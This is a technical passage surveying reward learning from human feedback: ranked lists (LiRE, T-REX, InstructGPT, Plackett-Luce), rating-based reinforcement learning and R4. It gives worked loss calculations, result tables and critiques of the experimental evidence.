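| 9th to 16th | 4 | 32 |

The finished list of 16 clips gives an order for all 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. If the person had used the same 49 comparisons on separate pairs, the reward model would have only 49 pairs to learn from, but those pairs would cover 98 different clips instead of 16.

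The person judged at most 49 of the 120 pairs and the program inferred the rest by transitivity, so the pairs are not independent. For example, if B beat A and C beat B, the program infers that C beats A without a direct comparison. There are about $2^{44}$ ways to order 16 clips, so the list contains only about as much information as 44 independent yes-or-no answers.

Mistakes spread the same way. Suppose 15 clips are correctly ordered from worst to best, and the 16th is better than all of them. The program compares it with the 8th clip, then the 12th, the 14th and the 15th. If the person gets only the last answer wrong, the new clip lands one place too low and one pair is wrong. If the person gets only the first answer wrong, the new clip lands just below the 8th, and eight pairs are wrong. With separate pairs, one wrong answer always produces one wrong pair.

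An error early in the construction can also put later clips in the wrong place. Suppose the person wrongly ranks a good clip X below a bad clip Y, and the program then compares a middling clip Z with X. The person correctly says that Z is worse, so the program puts Z at the bottom of the list, below Y, even though Z is better than Y. However, the most damaging errors are between clips of very different quality, and people are less likely to confuse those.

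### Earlier uses of rankings

Rankings were in use before LiRE. Brown, Goo and colleagues presented T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). T-REX learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Methods that imitate demonstrations have trouble doing better than the demonstrator, but a reward model that captures why some demonstrations are better than others can give even higher scores to behaviour that none of them contain.

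For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 games played by partly trained agents and ranked them by their true scores. This gave 66 pairs of whole games. To get more training data, they cut clips from the games and trained a pair classifier to predict which clip came from the higher-ranked game. For most games they used 6,000 pairs of clips. Some labels were wrong, since a low-ranked game can contain good moments, but the method needed no further judgements while the policy was training.

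The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 points and the trained policy averaged 221. In Hero, the policy scored zero. These figures are for the best of three training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

Brown and colleagues also replaced the true ranking with judgements from workers on Mechanical Turk. Six workers judged each pair of demonstrations in each left-right order, and the majority vote decided which was better. Depending on the game, the majority was right on 59% to 88% of pairs, and the policies beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the majority was right least often, the policy scored almost nothing. Nobody checked that the votes formed a consistent order, so this experiment tested noisy comparisons more than rankings.

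Three years later, OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers to the same prompt to collect comparisons faster. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

At first the researchers mixed the pairs from all prompts together in random order, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so the model could train on the same text in eight separate updates during one pass. Ouyang and colleagues instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses. If a prompt has $K$ answers, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the better and worse answer in a pair,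 the loss for the prompt is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs.

Keeping the pairs together stopped the overfitting and made the model much more accurate on held-out data, although the researchers did not give figures for the improvement. It also reduced computation, because the model scored each of the nine answers once instead of again for every pair that included it. Lambert points out that the averaging also helps because, without it, a prompt with nine answers would contribute six times as many terms to the loss as a prompt with four.

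### How LiRE builds and uses its lists

LiRE addresses how to obtain a long ranking with few questions, which neither T-REX nor InstructGPT did. A person can rank a handful of answers directly, but ranking dozens of video clips at once would be difficult. LiRE uses binary insertion, so the person only has to say which of two clips is better or that they are equally good. If the person calls a new clip equal to one in the list, the program puts the two in the same group and moves on to the next clip.

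Choi and colleagues usually stopped each list after 100 comparisons and began another, to include more variety. Ties made the lists longer. Without ties, 100 comparisons are guaranteed to place only 26 clips. In the main experiments, 100 comparisons placed about 47 clips, in nine groups on average, and each comparison yielded about 11 training pairs.

The reward model then trains on all pairs from a list, including ties, with the cross-entropy loss for comparisons. Choi and colleagues argue that this teaches the model "second-order preference", meaning how strongly one clip is preferred to another. If a list ranks A below B and B below C, then C must be preferred to A more strongly than to B.

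A ranked list gives much less information than a person's estimate of how much better one clip is than another. Clips with true returns of 0, 20 and 200 produce the same list as clips with returns of 0, 180 and 200. Any three scores in the right order also satisfy the condition that the gap between the best and worst clips is larger than either gap between neighbors. The benefit is more plausible in a long list of randomly chosen clips, where having many clips between two others suggests that those two differ greatly in quality.

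LiRE also changes the formula that turns returns into probabilities. In place of the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula, it uses the returns themselves:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}.$$

This requires positive returns, so the network's reward for each step lies between 0 and 2. Choi and colleagues call this formula a linear score function. It can represent the same probabilities as the exponential formula, but with different returns. Three clips with returns of 1, 2 and 3 under the exponential formula would need returns proportional to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 under the linear one. The gaps between successive clips, equal under the exponential formula, become 4.7 and 12.7. The linear function therefore exaggerates differences among the best clips, which may help a policy distinguish excellent behaviour from good behaviour.

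The linear formula also changes what comparisons leave undetermined. Multiplying all returns by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged, but adding a constant does not. The choice of formula, rather than people's judgements, now sets the zero point.

### Results on robot tasks

D4RL, a popular collection of recorded robot behaviour, is a poor offline test of reward models because some algorithms learn good policies from it even when the rewards are completely wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore made new data sets from Meta-World, which simulates robot-arm tasks, and DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates tasks including walking and hopping. They checked that a reward of zero everywhere led to much worse policies than the true reward.

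A simulated labeller compared clips of 25 steps by their true returns. It labelled two clips as equal if their returns differed by less than 12.5, out of a possible 250. The main experiments used 500 or 1,000 comparisons and six training runs. The baselines included a plain pair classifier trained on separate pairs, a version with a transformer network, a method that chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and two methods that trained a policy without a reward model.

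These are the success rates on the main Meta-World data with 500 comparisons, in percent:

| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Separate pairs | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press from above | 88.3 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| Box close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| Dial turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 79.1 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| Button press with wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
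| Sweep into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| Drawer open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Lever pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 95.7 |

LiRE did far better than separate pairs on most tasks, and on two it even beat the true reward. But on three tasks the plain pair classifier was no better than a reward of zero, which makes it a weak opponent. LiRE also differs from it in both the lists and the linear score function. Choi and colleagues tested these two changes separately, and later repeated part of the test with much longer training of the reward model. Averaging their results over the eight tasks gives:

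| Training data and length | Exponential | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, 300 passes | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| Lists, 300 passes | 45.9 | 74.8 |
| Separate pairs, 5,000 passes | 56.7 | Not reported |
| Lists, 5,000 passes | 74.6 | 81.0 |

After 300 passes through the data, lists alone added only about 5 percentage points, and most of the gain depended on the linear function. After 5,000 passes, lists added 18 points with the ordinary exponential formula. The benefit of lists therefore doesn't depend on the linear function, and much of that function's apparent advantage came from stopping the training early. The 81.0 figure is slightly uncertain because two tasks have the same mean and spread in the published results, which may be a copying error.

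Longer lists helped too. When Choi and colleagues put all 500 comparisons into one list instead of five, success rose from 67% to 78% on the button press from above and from 96% to 99% on the lever pull. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already linked comparisons by testing each new clip against one chosen earlier. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, this method produced lists with only 2.3 groups on average. With the linear function and 500 comparisons, its average success over the eight tasks was 61.8%, between the averages for separate pairs and LiRE.

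Wrong answers harmed LiRE less than the example of the 16 clips might suggest. Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the simulated answers at random. On the lever pull, LiRE with 30% of answers reversed still beat separate pairs with none reversed. The test is demanding in one respect, because random reversals affect easy comparisons as often as hard ones. Coarser answers were a bigger problem on one task, the button press from above, where LiRE lost its advantage when the labeller called clips equal for differences of up to 25.

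In the only test with human judgements, one of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method on a new data set for the button press. With the exponential formula, the success rate was 38% for separate pairs and 78% for LiRE. With the linear function, it was 43% and 91%. These differences are large, but they come from one task and one person, who had helped to design LiRE.

Later papers have used the data sets, including *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Gao, Shi and colleagues retested LiRE with 100 and 200 comparisons in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). LiRE beat the plain pair classifier on six of eight tasks at both sizes. However, their plain classifier reached 98% on the lever pull with 100 comparisons, whereas Choi and colleagues' had reached only 51% with 500.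 Differences in how researchers train the same baseline can evidently affect results as much as a new method does.

Each question in LiRE depends on the answer to the previous one, so several people cannot work on the same list at once, though they could build separate lists.

### The probability of a whole ranking

LiRE breaks its lists into pairs for training. The alternative is to give a probability to the whole ranking at once, usually with the Plackett-Luce model. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) traces it to work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, and describes it as a sequence of choices. A person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and continues until one remains. Each choice follows the background formula for preferring one item to all the others, applied to the items still available. For $K$ items with scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$, numbered from best to worst as the person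 ranked them,

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R_j}}.$$

With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

If three clips, A, B and C, have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that A ranks first is $e^2/(e^2+e+1) = 0.665$. The chance that B then ranks above C is $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and its loss is $-\ln 0.486 = 0.721$. The reverse ranking has a probability of 0.024.

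The pairwise loss treats the same ranking as three separate judgements, with probabilities of 0.731 for A over B, 0.731 for B over C and 0.881 for A over C. Their product, 0.471, is close but not equal to 0.486, because separate judgements could also form a loop, which a ranking cannot contain.

A full ranking provides every stage of the sequence, while picking a favourite provides only the first. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), on a driving task and a lunar landing task, the reward learned from full rankings approached the true one faster than the reward learned from favourites. Ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five.

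Choi and colleagues tried training LiRE with a listwise loss based on the Plackett-Luce model, but the pairwise loss did better on five of the eight tasks with 500 comparisons and on six with 1,000. The largest difference was on the button press with a wall, where the pairwise loss reached 79% and the listwise loss 18%. The listwise loss did better on both sweeping tasks.

But their loss only approximated the formula above. They gave the groups in a list evenly spaced target scores and trained the model to match the chance of coming first that these scores implied for each clip. With the linear function, for example, three clips in three groups would have target chances of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, no matter how far apart the clips really were. Their result is therefore evidence against this approximation more than against the Plackett-Luce model.

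### Lists ranked by an AI model, 2026

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) used the full Plackett-Luce formula. In this study, GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, ranked images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. Each list contained three to five single images instead of clips. Unlike in LiRE, the agent kept collecting new experience. After a warm-up, the program requested four rankings in each of 182 training rounds.

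Katkuri and colleagues trained one set of reward models on whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss. They trained another by splitting rankings of the same length into pairs. A third method asked the vision-language model about one separate pair at a time, with the same number of requests. The average success rates over five training runs, in percent, were as follows:

| Training data | Loss | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
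|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of 3 | Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Lists of 3 | Pairwise | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Lists of 4 | Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Lists of 4 | Pairwise | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Lists of 5 | Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Lists of 5 | Pairwise | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Separate pairs | Pairwise | 89 | 39 | 38 |

The Plackett-Luce loss did better in three of the nine matched comparisons and the pairwise loss in six. Only the difference on the button press with lists of five, 26% against 7%, looked significant, and it did not stay significant after correcting for the number of tests. With five runs per method and results that ranged from 0% to 100% on the same task, the study could have missed a real difference of moderate size.

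Lists also had no consistent advantage over separate pairs, although a ranking of five images implies ten pairs and a separate comparison gives only one. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) notes that earlier theoretical guarantees for learning from rankings did not improve with longer lists either. In the 2026 experiments, the vision-language model's mistakes may have offset some of the benefit of the extra pairs. The model had to rank all the images even if the differences were subtle, whereas LiRE allows ties.

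The choice of images may matter more than the loss. In a small additional test on the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues asked for only one ranking of three images per round and trained with the Plackett-Luce loss. The policy succeeded 27% of the time over three runs when they picked the images at random, and 93% of the time when they picked images from different stages of the task.

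## Rating-based reinforcement learning, 2023: one clip at a time

Comparisons and rankings both require a person to judge clips against each other. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead showed people one clip at a time and asked them to place it in a class, such as bad, neutral or good. They released the method in 2023 and published it at AAAI, a conference on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The reward model is again a classifier, but it predicts the class of one clip rather than the winner of a pair.

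### The case against comparisons

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. It doesn't record how much better the chosen clip is, or whether either clip is good. White and colleagues worry that a policy could therefore settle into mediocre behaviour without the data showing how far it is from the goal. Allowing ties doesn't help, because a tie can mean that both clips are good or that both are bad.

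A rating with five classes can carry up to 2.3 bits, but only if people use all five equally often, which is unlikely early in training, when most behaviour is bad. If a person rates 90% of clips bad, 8% neutral and 2% good, a rating carries about 0.54 bits on average. Comparisons avoid this problem because either of two randomly chosen clips is equally likely to be the better one.

Ratings also put all the clips on one scale. If a person rates 50 clips good and 50 bad, those 100 ratings imply an order for 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, whereas 100 separate comparisons directly order only 100. As with LiRE's lists, the 2,500 pairs are not independent, and one careless rating can put dozens of them in the wrong order.

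Researchers had trained agents on scores before. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict this feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because the method assumes that the person has already considered where an action leads. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, had an expert score whole grasps by a robot hand on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. Their reward model included an estimate of the noise in the scores, and the program requested a new score only when the model's uncertainty was large compared with that noise. The robot learned to pick up a heavy box in three trials, using 6, 12 and 27 scores. However, the reward model had little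 to learn, because its only inputs were the forces at the fingertips.

### From a rating to a loss

White and colleagues start from each clip's predicted return $\hat R$, with later rewards discounted. They then rescale the returns of all the rated clips so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\hat R - \hat R_{\min}}{\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min}}.$$

To turn a normalised return into a class, the method needs boundaries between the classes. It sets them so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there. Suppose a person has rated ten clips, calling four bad, three neutral and three good, and the reward model currently gives the clips these normalised returns, in order:

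0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90, 1

The boundary between bad and neutral is 0.40, halfway between the fourth and fifth values, and the boundary between neutral and good is 0.70, halfway between the seventh and eighth. The boundaries depend on how many clips the person gave each rating, not on which clips, so the four clips below 0.40 may not be the four that the person called bad. A stricter person who called eight of the ten clips bad would move the first boundary up to 0.825. The method can therefore adapt to strict and lenient raters without advance information about their strictness.

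Write $B_0 = 0, B_1, \dots, B_n = 1$ for the boundaries of $n$ classes, numbered from 0 for the worst to $n-1$ for the best. The probability that the person puts a clip in class $i$ is

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}.$$

If the return lies between the two boundaries of a class, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. For every other class it is zero or negative, so the class that contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ represents how reliably people rate, and White and colleagues illustrate the formula with $k = 30$.

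The loss is again the cross-entropy loss, added up over all rated clips:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{clips}} \ln Q_{\text{chosen class}}.$$

For the clip with a normalised return of 0.5, the calculation goes as follows:

| Class | Range | Exponent | Probability | Loss if the person chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.4 | −30 × 0.5 × 0.1 = −1.5 | 0.1065 | 2.24 |
| Neutral | 0.4 to 0.7 | −30 × 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.6 | 0.8697 | 0.14 |
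| Good | 0.7 to 1 | −30 × (−0.2) × (−0.5) = −3.0 | 0.0238 | 3.74 |

If the person rated this clip good, training raises its return relative to the others. With $k = 1$, the three probabilities would be 0.33, 0.35 and 0.31, and the rating would hardly depend on the return.

The formula looks unlike the Bradley-Terry model, but the two are close relatives. Dividing the probabilities of two neighbouring classes cancels the denominator and the squared terms, which leaves

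$$\ln \frac{Q_{i+1}}{Q_i} = k\,(B_{i+2} - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1}).$$

With only two classes, bad and good, this becomes $P(\text{good}) = \sigma\big(k(\tilde R - B_1)\big)$, the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula with the class boundary in place of the second clip.

The lowest and highest classes are most probable when the return is at the ends of the scale, not exactly halfway between the class's boundaries, as White and colleagues write. Their description is roughly right for the middle classes. In the example, a clip at 0.85, the midpoint of the good class, has a 93.7% chance of a "good" rating, and a clip at 1 has a 99.6% chance. Training therefore pushes clips in the best and worst classes towards the ends of the scale and gathers those in the middle classes near their midpoints, even if the clips within a class differ in quality. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) proved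 in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that, as a result, the reward a person has in mind may not minimise the loss.

The normalisation also removes the fixed reference point that the ratings contain. If the reward model added the same amount to every return, or multiplied every return by the same positive number, the normalised returns, the boundaries and the loss would not change. Training would also give the same result if the person called the three classes good, very good and excellent. A person can now record that two clips are both bad, which was one of the main arguments for ratings, but the reward model learns only that they are worse than the clips in the higher classes.

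### How many classes to use

White and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated labeller, which divided the range of possible returns into equal parts and rated each clip by its true return. It gave 1,000 ratings for Walker, a two-legged robot, and 2,000 for Quadruped, a four-legged one. The baseline was a pair classifier trained on the same number of simulated comparisons. Each result is an average of ten training runs.

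On Walker, performance rose with the number of classes, and five or six classes beat comparisons. On Quadruped, two or three classes beat comparisons and larger numbers did worse. White and colleagues suspect that equally spaced class boundaries caused the worse results on Quadruped. This explanation is incomplete. If most clips earned low returns, equal spacing should have made the ratings most lopsided with two classes, but two classes did well.

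The same research group reran the method on six tasks in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), again with simulated ratings and ten runs. The average returns were:

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 633 | 606 | 723 | 798 |
| Quadruped | 454 | 308 | 228 | 200 |
| Ball in cup | 706 | 789 | 698 | 829 |
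| Cheetah | 163 | 239 | 205 | 235 |
| Finger spin | 531 | 512 | 558 | 560 |
| Cartpole | 342 | 403 | 350 | 307 |

Results on Walker and Quadruped again moved in opposite directions, by more than chance would easily explain. The other four tasks show no clear trend. A developer starting a new task therefore has little basis for choosing the number of classes, and the best result in such a table overstates what they would achieve by choosing one setting in advance.

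The formula may contribute to the problem, because narrower classes make its probabilities less certain unless $k$ increases too. With $k = 30$ and three equally wide classes, a clip at the middle of the neutral class has a 93% chance of being rated "neutral". With six classes, a clip at the middle of the third class has only a 52% chance of being rated in that class. Adding classes without changing $k$ amounts to assuming a less reliable rater.

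For people, the difficulty is telling the classes apart. One of White's co-authors rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated runner, using each number of classes from two to eight, with three training runs per number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues attribute the decline at eight to the difficulty of giving each class a clear meaning. Daniel and colleagues had already cited psychological experiments in which people could distinguish about 3 to 15 levels (1.6 to 3.9 bits) of a stimulus that varied in one respect. The Cheetah result fits this range, but it comes from one person who knew the method.

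### Twenty people, thirty minutes per method

White and colleagues then tested ratings against comparisons in a study with 20 participants who had no experience of the tasks. Seven trained Cheetah to run as fast as possible, seven trained the swimming robot Swimmer, and six tried to teach the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Before starting, participants watched examples of good and bad behaviour. They used both methods in random order, for 30 minutes each, with a ten-minute break in between, and filled in a questionnaire after each method. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The policy trained while participants answered and continued after they left, up to four million steps.

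On average, ratings did about as well as comparisons on Cheetah and better on Swimmer, and policies trained with ratings improved quickly early in training on both. When one author repeated these two tasks, with a single run for each method, ratings also gave better results. Hopper had no true reward for a backflip, so White and colleagues watched videos of the best policy from each method. Both policies could do the backflip, and the researchers thought the one learned from ratings was closer to what they had in mind.

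The groups were too small to show much more than that ratings can work. One of the seven rating runs on Cheetah failed, with a final reward below −10, while every other run on that task ended above zero. White and colleagues suggested that the participant may not have understood the task. They added an analysis of only the top three participants, in which ratings consistently did better. This is weak evidence because it selects people by their results. The best three of seven draws from a normal distribution average 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, so if two methods are equally good on average, the one with more variable results will look better. Users of a new method also can't know beforehand whether they will be among the top three.

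Ratings had a clearer advantage in the questionnaires. Participants found comparisons more demanding and difficult, felt more insecure and discouraged when giving them, and thought they had done the task better with ratings. However, they were evenly split on which method they liked more. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Ratings were also faster. The figures below combine the published speeds with the number of clips in each question:

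| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per minute | 14.03 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per answer | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Clips watched per minute | 14.03 | 17.4 |
| Answers in 30 minutes | About 421 | About 261 |

A comparison took 6.9 seconds, about 60% longer than a rating. On Cheetah it took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many pairs looked alike. But a comparison involves two clips, so overall participants judged more clips per minute when comparing. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison for clips of about the same length, which suggests that the interface and the task affect speed as much as the format does.

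The study also used only two rating classes. A rating of good or bad carries at most one bit, as a comparison does, so the study did not test the argument that ratings are more informative. Two classes had been among the worst settings in the author's own trial on Cheetah. More classes might have improved the results, although each rating might then have taken longer.

Participants could still convey more information in half an hour by rating, because they gave more answers, but only if they used the two classes evenly enough. If fewer than about 15% of the clips are good, a rating carries less than 0.62 bits on average, and the faster pace no longer makes up for the lower information per answer. This is likely early in training, when the policy does almost everything badly. But comparing two nearly identical failures may also give the reward model little information about the task, even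 if the person chooses one.

### Unbalanced classes and drifting standards

White and colleagues list unbalanced classes among the method's weaknesses. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, as the rater. Early in training, Gemini rated most clips bad, and many of the small batches used to train the reward model contained clips from only one class.

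This distorts the class boundaries, which in their version depend on the clips in the batch. If every clip in a batch is bad, the bad class takes up the whole range from 0 to 1. Normalisation stretches the returns to fill that range, so the least bad clip gets the value 1, the same as an excellent clip would in another batch. The reward model then tends to predict the most common class for every clip.

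Luu and colleagues made sure that every batch contained clips from all classes and gave rare classes more weight in the loss. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, to limit the damage from wrong ratings. For one clip this is the sum over all classes of the gap between the predicted probability and the correct value, which is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The sum simplifies to

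$$\text{loss} = 2\,(1 - Q_{\text{chosen class}}).$$

This loss cannot exceed 2, whereas the cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. For the clip with a normalised return of 0.5, a rating of neutral gives a loss of 0.26, bad gives 1.79 and good gives 1.95. A very surprising rating therefore gives a loss hardly larger than a moderately surprising one does.

On three robot-arm tasks, with three training runs each, removing either the balancing or the new loss made the policies worse. The new loss helped more than the balancing. This is consistent with the rater often making mistakes, but it doesn't show that the same loss would be best for ratings from people.

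Luu and colleagues also compared their method with one that used the same number of questions to get comparisons from the same model instead of ratings. The two methods did about equally well at opening a drawer, but ratings did much better on household tasks in a simulated kitchen, where there were only about 75 questions per task. Here too the best number of classes varied. Two worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, which either succeeds or fails. Three worked best for the drawer, which can be partly open, and four was worse on both tasks.

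People also give unbalanced ratings. In a user study by Kharyal and colleagues, some participants put only one clip in some of their rating classes.

White and colleagues also warn that a person's standards may change as they tire or lose attention. Knox and Stone had conjectured in 2009 that trainers expect more of an agent as it improves. Suppose a person rates a clip with a true return of 40 "good" in the first few minutes, then half an hour later rates a clip with a true return of 60 "bad" because the robot can now do better. The loss then trains the reward model to score the worse clip higher. Matching the class sizes doesn't prevent this, because it applies the same boundaries to early and late ratings. Comparisons are less affected, because the person judges both clips at the same time and by the same standard.

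Ratings also don't distinguish between clips in the same class. This matters most near the end of training. Once a person rates nearly every clip from the policy as good, further ratings contain almost no information about how to improve it, but the person could still say which of two good clips is better. White and colleagues therefore suggest using ratings to guide the policy at first and comparisons to refine it later, though they did not test this combination.

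### Later versions of the method

Wu and colleagues reran the original method and also used the ratings a second time, while training the policy. They added a term meant to push the policy away from the clips in every class except the highest. The push is strongest for the lowest class, and each class has about half the weight of the one below it. The program fits one normal distribution to the clips in a class and another to the policy's current behaviour, then measures how far apart the two are.

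This raised the average return in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes. The largest gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful because the published average and standard error for that setting, 742.05 and 50.99, are identical to those for Walker with four classes, probably because of a copying error.

Another version combines classification with regression. In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) argue that the cross-entropy loss ignores the order of the classes, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This is true of an ordinary classifier with a separate output for each class, but not of the rating formula, in which all the probabilities depend on where one number falls between ordered boundaries. In the ten-clip example, a clip with a normalised return of 0.1 has a loss of about 6.3 if the person rates it neutral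 and 17.1 if they rate it good.

Regression does add something that the original method lacks, which is an absolute level. A clip of $T$ steps with a rating of $y$, counting from 0 for the worst class, gets the target return

$$R_{\text{target}} = \ln(1 + \alpha T y),$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the reward model trains to bring its predicted return, before normalisation, close to the target. For a clip of 50 steps, the targets are 0 for bad, 3.26 for neutral and 3.93 for good. A bad clip should now have a return of zero, whatever the other clips are like. But the logarithm also makes the step from bad to neutral almost five times as large as the step from neutral to good. Nothing in the person's ratings supports that spacing.

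The two losses enter a weighted sum, and the program learns the weights:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \ln \lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \ln \lambda_2.$$

If a loss currently has the value $\ell$, the total is lowest when $\lambda^2 = \ell$, which gives that loss a weight of $1/(2\ell)$. The task with the smaller loss therefore gets the larger weight. This helps in practice because the scale of the targets doesn't affect the balance between the two tasks. If the targets and predicted returns were ten times as large, the squared error would be a hundred times as large and its weight would be a hundredth of what it was.

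Wu and colleagues tested this version on the same six tasks, with 2,000 simulated ratings, two to six classes, ten runs for each setting and $k$ fixed at 30. The combination consistently beat the original method, and with a suitable number of classes it also beat a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. It usually did better than classification alone, regression alone or a fixed equal weighting, though a simpler variant did slightly better in some settings on Walker and Cartpole. The simulated labeller never changed its rating boundaries, so these tests don't measure how well the method would handle a person whose standards drift.

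## R4, 2026: ratings used only as an order

White and colleagues' method needs boundaries between the rating classes to turn a predicted return into probabilities. Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), which Kharyal and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, removes these boundaries and uses the ratings only to put clips in order.

### The pull towards the midpoint

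The earlier loss gathers the clips of a middle class near its midpoint, so it can favour a wrong reward over the true one.

Suppose four clips have true returns of 0, 20, 80 and 100. A person who makes no mistakes rates the first bad, the next two neutral and the last good. The table shows the results of the earlier formula, with $k = 30$, for the true reward and for a wrong reward that gives both neutral clips a return of 50.

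| | True reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 0, 20, 80, 100 | 0, 50, 50, 100 |
| Class boundaries (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Loss for each neutral clip | 0.065 | 0.007 |
| Loss for the bad clip and for the good clip | 0.065 each | 0.004 each |
| Total loss | 0.260 | 0.022 |

The wrong reward has about a twelfth of the correct reward's loss, even though it gives the same value to a clip worth 20 and a clip worth 80. A policy trained on it would gain nothing by improving from 20 to 80. A larger $k$ reduces this advantage in loss, because the formula then gives nearly full probability to the right class anywhere inside that class's boundaries.

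Kharyal and colleagues' proof uses a similar counterexample, in which the true reward puts every clip of a class slightly above the midpoint. They overlook that the best and worst classes go to the ends of the scale instead. Their conclusion still holds, because the loss is still lowest when all the clips of a class are at a single point.

### From returns to ranks

R4 numbers the $n$ classes from 0 for the worst to $n-1$ for the best. Training repeats four steps:

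1. A program draws one clip at random from each class.
2. The reward model predicts the return of each clip, with later rewards discounted.
3. A sorting procedure turns the returns into ranks, from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest.
4. An optimiser adjusts the reward model to reduce the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

If $r_i$ is the rank of clip $i$ and $c_i$ is its rating, the loss is

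$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - c_i)^2.$$

Each class supplies exactly one clip, so if the model puts the clips in the right order, every rank equals its rating and the loss is zero.

Kharyal and colleagues give an example with three clips, numbering the classes from 1. The ratings are 2, 3 and 1, but the model's ranks are 1, 3 and 2. The model has the best clip right and has swapped the other two, so the loss is

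$$\frac{(1-2)^2 + (3-3)^2 + (2-1)^2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Swapping the best and worst clips instead would give a loss of 8/3, four times as much. With exact ranks, the loss equals $(n^2-1)(1-\rho)/6$, where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising $\rho$, which is 0.5 in the example.

An optimiser cannot learn from ordinary ranks. A rank stays the same while a return changes slightly, then jumps when one clip overtakes another, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually when returns are close. For two clips with returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, the standard version of the procedure gives the first clip the rank

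$$r_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R_1 - R_2}{2\tau},$$

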